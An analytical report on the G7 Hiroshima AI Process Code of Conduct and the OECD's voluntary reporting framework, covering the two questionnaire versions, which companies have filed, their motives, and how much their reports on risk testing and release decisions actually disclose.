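# AI companies' reporting under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct

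## The Code of Conduct and the rules for reporting on it

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to agree on how organisations should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a voluntary Code of Conduct, a list of 11 actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run a questionnaire in which companies and other organisations describe how they apply the Code. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers as a report in a public register on its website. The questionnaire and the rules for filing it form the reporting framework.

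Participation is voluntary, which raises the question of whether a questionnaire designed by governments can hold AI companies to account. Accountability here means that outsiders can learn what a company does, judge it against a standard, verify what it reports and impose a consequence when it falls short. A listed company's annual accounts meet all four conditions because the company publishes its figures, accounting rules fix how to calculate them, an outside auditor examines them, and regulators and investors can punish false statements. A detailed description of an AI company's safety testing meets only the first condition if outsiders cannot check it and the company faces no consequence when it is wrong. AI companies have also made voluntary promises at international summits, above all in Seoul in May 2024, so the value of the reporting depends partly on what it adds to those promises.

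### From the Hiroshima summit to the questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces what followed. The leaders welcomed the Code on 30 October 2023 in the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the Code itself, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments promised to propose monitoring tools "to help organizations stay accountable".

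G7 ministers took up that promise in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, formally the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024). They wanted monitoring to "foster accountability in the development of advanced AI systems" and to find out whether the Code was having any effect. They limited monitoring to organisations that had chosen to commit to the Code.

The OECD then drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing. The OECD opened the finished version on 7 February 2025, with a press release inviting the first reports by 15 April.

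Some of the companies that would later answer the questions helped to shape them. Of the 17 task force members listed in OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 14 are companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. There was good reason to consult developers, because they know which safety practices exist and what they can describe without giving away secrets. But they also had an interest in questions that they could answer comfortably. The task force included few outside critics, though the list is not evidence that any company softened a question.

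### The 11 actions

The actions fall into four rough groups. The first group, Actions 1 and 2, concerns risk. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during a system's release (Action 1), and keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards (Action 2). The dangers the G7 names under Action 1 include offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

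Three more actions concern openness. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do (Action 3), share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities (Action 4), and disclose their governance and risk management policies (Action 5). Another three concern security and protection. Developers should guard their models, including against insiders (Action 6), help users recognise AI-generated content (Action 7), and protect personal data and intellectual property (Action 11). The remaining actions cover safety research (Action 8), work on problems such as climate change and health (Action 9), and international technical standards (Action 10).

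The Code is a loose standard for judging a company. Developers should take "appropriate measures" in proportion to the risk, and many of the more specific requests apply only "as appropriate" or where technically feasible. The G7 set no test that a model must pass and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Action 3 is firmer than most because it calls for a transparency report on every significant new release and lists what the report should include, such as the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave). But even for this action, careful readers could disagree about whether a company had done enough.

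### Version 1: 39 questions

The OECD divided its questionnaire into seven sections, each corresponding to some of the Code's actions, and kept those sections when it revised the questions in 2026.

| Section | Actions covered | Questions in version 1 (2025) | Numbered questions in version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
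| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* required companies to explain how they define "unreasonable risks", whether and when they test systems in secure environments, and how they keep their systems from revealing confidential data.

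Some questions were about whether a company does something, and others were about how. For example, companies were given a choice of yes or no when asked whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers only "yes", which was all the question required. Readers learn that the practice exists, but not which incidents the company looked at or what it changed as a result. Companies also had to describe how they test whether a system is fit to leave development. Outsiders can compare such a description with the company's other publications and its later conduct. Many questions combined the two types, such as whether relevant staff receive training in risk management and, if so, how.

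Several questions also combined separate topics. One covered a company's use of risk metrics, the channels through which outsiders can report problems, and its rewards for people who do so. A company could fill in the answer box by writing about only one of these. The OECD did not ask for test scores or numbers of incidents. It also set no length or fixed format, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and each company could decide whether to write about particular models or the whole organisation. This flexibility made it easier for very different organisations to take part, but harder for readers to compare them.

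### How a report reaches the register

An organisation can file if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or has adopted the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The OECD set out these conditions and the other filing rules in its original list of questions and answers. Filers complete an online form, and the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that this takes three to four hours. They must also attest that, as far as they know when they file, everything in the report is correct.

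Under the same rules, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. They do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD may ask for further information that it will not publish, but the rules do not specify when. It then publishes the whole report online and lists the organisation, with its name and logo, under the "HAIP Brand", a mark for participants in the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or AI systems, or certify that it complies with the Code.

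Organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, although the OECD's press releases only describe them as "welcome" or "invited" to update. The OECD may remove an organisation from the Brand page on any of four grounds:

- it turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has let more than a year pass without reporting;
- it has not responded in time to a request for a complementary submission between yearly reports;
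- it acted in a way that does not match its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last of these makes the truth of a report matter after publication. Since OECD staff do not verify the substance of reports, a journalist, researcher, regulator or employee would most likely be the one to expose a false claim. The rules do not specify where that person should complain, who would decide the case or how long a decision should take. The penalty is removal from a web page, and the word "may" leaves even that to the OECD's discretion.

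### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the main aim is to widen participation, especially among small and medium-sized firms. The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is available as a Word file for internal preparation, but organisations submit their answers through an online form. It has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but most have follow-ups, so the lower count is a poor guide to the work involved.

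Respondents now start by choosing one or more roles. Model developers build and train AI models, application developers turn models into products or services, and deployers use those products or services. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. For example, the question about sources of training data is mainly for model developers, while the one about telling users they are dealing with an AI system is for application developers and deployers. Many questions are recommended for more than one role, and respondents may also answer questions meant for other roles.

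Tick-boxes replace much of the free text. To describe how it finds risks, a company now goes through a list of more than a dozen practices, such as internal red-teaming, red-teaming by independent third parties and assessments for vulnerable groups. This makes reports easier to compare, because in version 1 a company could write a long paragraph without mentioning outside testing, whereas now readers can see the empty box. A tick gives little detail, though, because a company that ran one small exercise can tick the same box as one with a permanent testing team.

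The required follow-up questions partly make up for this. Companies must describe who has the authority to release a system, what evidence that person or body needs and what safeguards must be in place. They could once simply answer "yes" on incident reports, but must now explain how they use the reports to update risk assessments and trigger corrective action. They must also explain how they set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", or describe their decision process if they have no formal thresholds. The OECD cites the Seoul commitments for this question. Two other items, on testing in under-represented languages and publishing data on how people use AI, draw on the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of company pledges from the 2026 summit in India.

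The OECD also added questions about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools and little human supervision. Companies that develop or deploy such systems indicate whether they limit what an agent may do, let people interrupt it, monitor its behaviour and log its actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", one of the few places in the form where a company can state outright that it lacks a safeguard. Throughout the questionnaire, companies can name the tools and metrics they use from an OECD catalogue or propose new ones. Readers may learn that two companies use the same benchmark, but the OECD still does not ask for their scores.

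Some wording became milder in version 2.0. The list of research topics in version 1 included bias, disinformation and fairness. The corresponding boxes in version 2.0 are "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity". A question about research to minimise socio-economic and environmental "risks" now uses the word "considerations" instead. Fairness still appears in a separate question about training data.

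### Whether the filing rules still apply

The checking and delisting rules date from version 1, and it is unclear whether all of them still apply after the revision. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* page still included them on 18 June 2026, three weeks after the launch, under a heading that described version 2.0 as a pilot. By 30 November, however, the OECD's register, *Browse Reports*, carried a disclaimer that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. The OECD's March 2026 disclaimer had no such sentence.

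The two texts can both be right, because OECD staff never promised to assess substance and can confirm a company's home country or click on its links without reviewing what it has written. Taken literally, though, "review" and "screen" would also rule out looking for unanswered questions. The launch announcements did not withdraw the earlier rules, and on 27 June OECD's *HAIP Brand* page still directed readers to the eligibility criteria. The formal checks and the grounds for delisting probably remain OECD policy, but the latest evidence for this is from June 2026. On either reading, the OECD publishes what companies write without first verifying it.

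Version 2.0 changed what counts as a complete report. Asterisks mark the required questions, but many of them offer "Not applicable" as an answer, so a complete report can contain little information. The Word file also lacks the box that companies ticked in version 1 to attest to the accuracy of their answers, although the June rules still required the attestation and the register's disclaimer makes filers solely responsible for accuracy. In November 2026, the OECD still listed some organisations that had missed the yearly deadline and whose only report dated from spring 2025. This does not prove that the OECD has abandoned the deadline, because delisting is optional and applies to the Brand page, not the register.

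## Who has filed reports, and why

Filing is voluntary. The register lists every report with the organisation's name, country and publication date, so anyone can see which companies filed, which filed again a year later, and which promised to file but have not. These details do not explain why companies file. The best evidence on their motives comes from interviews with companies and a survey of people who work on AI.

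### The first 25 reports

The OECD announced the first 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the register lists six more filed by the end of 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first to file. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was too, along with two firms with fewer than 10 employees each: the Romanian company MGOIT and the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI.

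Bogen and colleagues sorted the first 24 filers by size. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than 10. The 25th, the Indian IT company Infosys, filed at the end of December.

Most of the large companies that had pledged to take part filed quickly. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, names ten firms that pledged in advance to join the first round. Nine have reports dated April 2025, and the tenth, Amazon, filed on 31 October.

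### Renewals and newcomers

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's register listed 35 reports from the second round. Companies submitted 31 of them between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and four more appeared in November. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had also filed in 2025 and 19 from newcomers, bringing the total number of organisations that have filed at least once to 44.

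| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 (to 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Few of the newcomers train large models. The main exception is Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The other newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research service Jus Mundi. The OECD wanted this wider range of filers when it revised the questionnaire. Many of them use AI in ways that carry real risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that had filed by September build or deploy AI agents. But the rise from 25 to 35 reports has added little public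 information about the few companies that train the most powerful models.

More than half of the newcomers are French. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press kit from the French economy ministry's Direction générale des Entreprises, lists getting developers to publish how they manage risk as one of its aims. The timing suggests that encouragement from a national government works, although the simpler questionnaire came out in the same week and may also have helped. However, Italy held the presidency in 2024, while the OECD was developing the questionnaire, and no Italian organisation has ever filed. No organisation from the United Kingdom has filed either.

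Nine of the first 25 filers had not renewed by 30 November: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake Research & Education Service. All nine reports were past the OECD's 12-month limit, though ABEJA's was past it by less than two weeks. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, did renew.

Even the companies that renewed mostly did so late. Fourteen of the 16 filed their first report by April 2025 and their next in June 2026 or later. The OECD launched the new questionnaire only at the end of May, so it would be unfair to infer much from the delay. Still, the 12-month limit has had little visible effect on when companies file.

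There is no sign that the OECD has delisted anyone. All 25 reports from 2025 are still on the register, including the nine that have lapsed, although the register would not show removals from the Brand page.

### Promises to file

When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it published a list of organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. Of the 55 organisations on the list, 20 had filed by 30 November. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando were among the 35 that had not. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi filed but were not on the list.

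The OECD set no deadline for the 35 pledges, so it would be too harsh to call them broken. It asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, and it now plans to use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Five of the nine companies whose reports have lapsed were on the list, which suggests that they had not decided to drop out. Even so, six months after publicly promising to fill in a questionnaire, little more than a third of these organisations had done it. The big firms that pledged before the first round had a much better record.

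### Developers missing from the register

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed, though all three come from eligible countries. Meta and Mistral AI sat on the OECD's task force, as did Databricks, iGenius and Leonardo, which have not filed either. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues noted that fewer than half of the task force's members had submitted a report. OpenText has since submitted one.

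Mistral AI has at least pledged to report, whereas neither Meta nor xAI was on the May list. The register does not record why a company has not filed. A company might think the report would duplicate what it already publishes, see no reward for the work, or prefer not to answer the questions.

Other important developers cannot file. Chinese companies are ineligible because China meets none of the OECD's conditions. This excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades all three alongside American companies. Bogen and colleagues also identified 13 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria, that support the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group but whose companies may not be able to report.

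### What companies hope to gain

The most direct evidence on motives comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The three researchers, all at Japanese universities, approached all of the first 19 filers and interviewed 11 of them in April and May 2025. They spoke with each company for 30 to 45 minutes, usually with the people who had drafted its report, and promised anonymity.

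The 11 companies interviewed were all seven Japanese filers plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers used contact forms to request interviews with the other eight but could not arrange any, in some cases because nobody replied. Those eight were Anthropic, AI21 Labs, TELUS and all five small and medium-sized organisations that had filed by then. The study therefore describes the motives of large companies, mostly Japanese ones, and does not explain why a preparatory school or a tiny consultancy wanted to report. Publicity is one likely reason, since Bogen and colleagues found promotional language in some of the smaller firms' reports.

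The interviewees had written for five different audiences:

- Some wanted international bodies such as the OECD and the G7 to see them as leaders in responsible AI.
- Others were writing for governments and regulators, to show that they were ready for oversight and to influence future rules.
- Companies that sell to other businesses wanted to help clients decide whether to buy from them.
- A number were addressing the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.
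- Many also valued the report as a way to get their own departments to agree on how the company governs AI.

These different audiences may partly explain why the reports differ. A company that wants to reassure a client's engineers will write a longer, more technical report than one that wants to impress job applicants.

To complete the form, some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data and document practices for the first time. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to other departments and get their approval. Ema and colleagues told an OECD workshop that the deadline made this harder because it came just after the Japanese fiscal year ended in March. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, which would have been only part of the work for these companies.

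The benefit companies reported most consistently was that answering the questions made departments talk to each other, clarify who was responsible for what and review their procedures. *Reporting Framework*, a web page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promoting the scheme, also highlights these benefits. They are plausible, and they could matter for safety if a company discovers that nobody is responsible for an important decision. But the evidence is what participants said about their own companies, and the Tokyo study gives no example of a company changing a safety practice as a result. Bogen and colleagues asked the filers they surveyed whether reporting had encouraged changes to internal policy, but they published no tally of the answers.

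Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, called the reporting framework "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). It hoped that common expectations about transparency would make it easier for companies to operate across several jurisdictions. It also stressed that reporting was voluntary.

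Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made a similar argument in a July 2026 post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She described conflicting national rules as a central obstacle to responsible AI and the reporting framework as part of the answer. The Canadian software company OpenText used its participation for publicity, saying in a press release that taking part reinforced its role in responsible AI governance.

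These are interested parties, whose members and shareholders would benefit if a voluntary questionnaire replaced several sets of binding rules, or if customers treated a published report as a mark of quality. Their arguments may still be right, and a company with several regulators has good reason to want one set of questions. But their statements are evidence of what businesses want from reporting and do not show that customers or regulators have used the reports this way.

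### Who knows about the reports

Several of the Tokyo interviewees complained that few people inside or outside their companies understood what the reporting was for. One thought companies would have a strong incentive to report if shareholders and institutional investors began to value the reporting.

Bogen and colleagues surveyed awareness more widely. They recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels and received 110 responses, with researchers as the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the reporting framework, but not in detail. This was a convenience sample of people who chose to answer, so the figure is not an estimate for everyone who works on AI. Awareness in the field as a whole is probably lower, because people who follow these channels and volunteer for a survey about AI reporting are likely to know more about it than their colleagues do.

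The survey and some additional interviews reached people the Tokyo researchers had missed, including some at organisations that knew of the framework but had not filed. Some specialised companies thought it was meant for developers of large models, and some deployers did not see how it applied to them. Small firms often lacked the staff or policy knowledge to complete a report. Version 2.0 addresses some of these problems with its separate roles and tick-boxes. The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and that one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared.

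### The dispute over ranking

The companies' views on comparing reports were clearest at a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025. Most of the interviewees attended, along with Japanese officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. In a blog version of the study, the researchers described the concern that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and turn the reports into a way to signal performance.

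Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They argued that companies should get credit for being open and that anyone evaluating a report should consider the company's industry and cultural background. They did not object to checking whether reports are accurate, which they called "a fundamental prerequisite", but suggested that external audits might belong in a separate scheme.

They also warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If a ranking gave a point for every safety practice a report mentioned, companies would mention more practices, and their scores would rise without any AI system becoming safer.

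On the other hand, if nobody compares the reports, they put no pressure on companies, because a company neither loses from weak testing nor gains from strong testing. Bogen and colleagues similarly think that companies hoping to build a good reputation may have less reason to file if outsiders cannot tell whose practices are better. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. That is relevant to the Tokyo meeting, where many attendees worked for companies that a ranking would have covered.

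The fear that ranking would deter filing is not very convincing for the largest developers, because outsiders grade them whether or not they file. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Staying off the OECD's register did not keep Meta and xAI from being ranked. The fear is more reasonable for smaller companies, which might never be ranked unless they chose to file.

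Nobody has properly tested whether ranking would reduce the number of reports. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 made comparison easier, and more organisations filed than before. But the OECD did not score their answers, and the French campaign was bringing in new filers at the same time.

Goodhart's law is a good argument against crude scores but a weaker one against comparison in general. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the OECD let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic. A customer could then read what Microsoft and Google each wrote about handling incidents without anyone grading either company. How much the customer learned would depend on how much detail the companies gave.

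## What the reports disclose

Two teams have read the first round of reports as a whole. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 paper for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito, describes what 20 organisations wrote in each of the questionnaire's seven sections. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which total 500 pages by their published page counts, and paid more attention to how companies answered. The OECD has also begun to analyse 31 reports filed under version 2.0. All three analyses rely on what companies wrote about themselves.

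A later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number of reports used in the 2025 paper as 25. That cannot be right, because the last five reports of 2025 appeared between October and December, after the paper was published.

### What companies say they do

Companies evaluate risk in very different ways, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Some look at harms to society as a whole, and others at what could go wrong in a single application. Many use red-teaming or AI tools to search for weaknesses, and larger technology firms tend to have more advanced methods.

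Developers of highly capable models have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI, for example, wrote that a model it scores as "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model needs them before further development. Microsoft tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Google runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

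All three companies took these answers from their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The answers show that a threshold exists, but none gives a test result that would put a model over it, so an outsider could not tell whether a particular model had crossed it.

Much of the security work companies reported is standard in any large IT department, such as encryption, real-time monitoring and penetration testing (having people try to break into the company's systems). Companies also test models in secure environments and release them in stages. Google, for example, starts with its own staff, then adds trusted outside testers, and then opens a product to a small share of users. Only a few organisations were looking at security problems specific to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI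 with abilities as broad as a person's.

On incidents, the OECD found response plans, cooperation within the industry and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". Google and Anthropic both describe in their reports an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Neither description includes an example of information that members exchanged.

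Watermarking was one of the weaker areas. Most organisations tell users about AI through their policies and product design. Far fewer mark the content itself, for example with a watermark or a cryptographic signature that records where an image came from. Larger firms were piloting these tools, and some had moved beyond pilots. Microsoft wrote that every image from its Bing Image Creator carries a record of its origin. The OECD also found that companies work less with civil society than with governments and universities, and that firms selling to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts, which the public does not see.

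The OECD's summary quantifies these findings only as "many", "most" or "a small number", so readers cannot tell how common a practice is. The OECD also runs the reporting and has an interest in its success. In its press release for the paper, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that leading developers say they are taking such steps.

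### Why the first reports were hard to compare

The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read range from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company policy with material on particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or other approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one had described a particular model and the other its company-wide practices.

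A report's length is a poor indicator of how much it discloses. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Fayston Preparatory School's report is 14 pages long, and Anthropic's is 10.

A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other websites, some to add detail to an answer and others in place of one. When a link replaces an answer, the company can later edit or delete the linked page while the report keeps its original date. Someone who opens the report two years later may read a policy that did not exist when the company filed.

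The companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations, but few gave numbers such as error rates or benchmark results, so readers could not judge how well the safeguards worked. Most also did not distinguish current practices from pilots and plans. This matters more for accountability than the missing numbers, because a company that has only announced an outside review can sound much like one that holds a review before every release.

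On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they remove personal details from training data or stop a model from repeating what users typed into it. The reports' lack of detail was partly due to the questionnaire, because many of its questions asked only whether a company does something.

Telecoms operators and IT service firms wrote methodically about ethics committees, legal review and security, but said little about the dangers of the most advanced models. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but said little about governance. Large business software and cloud companies gave the fullest technical accounts, describing dedicated safety teams and automated testing.

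Bogen and colleagues concluded that developers of the large models that other companies build on, which are under intense public scrutiny, may give less detail than they could and "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems". These developers already publish safety frameworks, model documentation and policy pages, and they control what goes into them. When they answer a questionnaire, they can refer readers to those documents and avoid committing themselves to new statements. The researchers thought that competition and exposure to regulators probably shaped these choices.

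The study bases this finding on a handful of companies and words it cautiously. The finding fits Anthropic's report well. OpenAI and Google wrote about 30 pages each, so in their case the complaint must be about vagueness rather than brevity. A link to another document is not a sign of secrecy, because that document may be far more detailed than any answer in the form. The study discloses ties to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are relevant because it assessed reports from all three. It shows no obvious leniency towards large developers, whose vagueness is one of its main criticisms.

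### Four answers to one question

Version 1 of the form asked companies how they test whether a model or system is fit to leave development. This is one of the form's most important questions because testing protects the public only if a bad result can delay or stop a release. The table compares four large developers' answers from April 2025.

| Company | Length of whole report | Who does the testing | How results affect release |
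|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Not stated; one sentence directs readers to its website | Not stated |
| Google | 28 pages | Two internal red teams, AI agents, outside hackers and researchers | Results help "inform launch decisions" |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Internal testers, automated tools, a network of outside experts, government institutes and independent labs | Outside assessors' results inform its model review |
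| Microsoft | 60 pages | Product teams for most products, a separate internal team for high-risk ones | A launch readiness assessment includes a review of product teams' red-teaming |

In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly in the Transparency Hub on its website. One question had five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with a single sentence naming two sections of the Hub.

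On its linked page, *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes how it monitors its models after release and how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. It lists the G7 Code, the Seoul commitments and two other pledges as "related commitments" for the same work. Using one description for several promises is efficient, but it means that Anthropic's report to the OECD added almost nothing to what was already public.

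OpenAI gave the most concrete example of outside testing. Before it launched GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Over several months, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and two independent labs, METR and Apollo Research. This makes the claim easier to check, because each organisation can confirm or dispute its part. But OpenAI did not explain what the red-teamers found or whether their work delayed the launch, and it referred readers to its system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) for the details.

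The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains OpenAI's answers to a July 2025 survey. The passage on the safety institutes and independent labs is nearly word for word the one OpenAI sent to the OECD in April, with one more lab added. Because the survey question was narrower, covering tests on a specified model, OpenAI gave a more specific answer that also discussed the access assessors had to its o3 model.

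Google distinguished evaluations, which mainly measure known risks, from red-teaming, which can also find unknown ones. It listed offensive hacking, persuasion, child safety harms and "self-proliferation" (a model spreading copies of itself) among the risks it tests for. When asked how test results lead to action against risks, Google repeated two sentences about red-teaming almost unchanged from its earlier answer and referred readers back to it. Neither answer describes what happens after a bad result.

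Microsoft came closest to describing a procedure. Teams that build lower-risk products red-team their own work, and Microsoft reviews this before launch. For high-risk products, an internal team independent of the product teams does the red-teaming. This description is valuable because it lets outsiders see who checks whom, and because it covers ordinary products as well as the most powerful models. Microsoft also wrote that the science of evaluation is immature and that many common benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

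Even so, some of the 60 pages are padding. An introductory paragraph appears twice, and one answer refers to a "Section 5D", although the questionnaire's fifth section had only two questions. Much of the measurement work that Microsoft describes also appears in its annual report, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

In their answers, none of the four companies names the person or body that decides on a release, gives a result that would block one, or mentions a model it held back because of testing. A reader who already knew the companies' system cards and safety frameworks would have learned little. The main benefit was being able to compare four companies' answers to the same question in one place and see which had left out the link between testing and release.

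All four companies filed again in 2026. The new question, about who may release a system and on what evidence, directly covers much of what the 2025 answers lacked. However, companies are asked to answer "briefly" and can do so without disclosing any results.

### What version 2.0 changed in the answers

The OECD points out that the new format makes it possible to count how many organisations report a practice. The first detailed results, published on 1 December 2026, are about AI agents.

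The OECD found that 20 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen explained how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's whole life. Only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This matters because a model that is harmless when it drafts emails can do damage once it has permission to send them or delete files. One of the eight was a firm with fewer than 10 employees, so the practice does not require a large safety department.

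These figures are more informative than "many" and "most". They show that six organisations use or build agents without reporting any specific way of identifying the risks, a gap that would have been hard to find in the first round. Eight organisations described assessing the whole system, but the number that do so could be higher, since some may not have thought to mention it. It could also be lower, if some described what they intend to do.

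The other faults are only partly fixed. The OECD now asks for tools and metrics "currently in use", which should help readers tell practice from plans, at least for those items. Companies can still answer some questions with a web address instead of details, including the question about rewards for people who report problems. Test results remain optional, so readers can now compare which safeguards companies say they have, but not how well those safeguards work.

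Bogen and colleagues had recommended several of these changes, including a mix of structured and open questions and separate guidance for developers and deployers. They also wanted the OECD to publish short examples of good answers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has produced something similar, a guide that explains the purpose of each question and draws on common features and good practice in the first-round reports. This should help newcomers write fuller answers. It could also make reports more alike, which would make it harder to tell which companies have strong practices and which have only learned from the guide how to write good answers.

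They also proposed linking updates to events such as a serious incident or a large jump in capability, whereas the OECD relies on a yearly cycle. Anthropic's first report shows why this would help. It referred readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company did not file again for more than a year.

### Marking what someone else has checked

Reading the reports closely can reveal a vague answer, a missing safeguard or a contradiction between two documents, but it cannot establish that a company ran the tests it describes. A false answer may look the same as a true one, and a well-written report may reflect only the company's writing skill.

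Bogen and colleagues proposed that reports should show which parts an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit, when, and what they found. Readers could then give those parts more weight and treat the rest as the company's unaudited claims. Version 2.0 is a small step in this direction. Companies can tick a box for red-teaming by independent third parties and indicate whether a government AI safety institute took part, but they are not asked in that question for the testers' names or findings.

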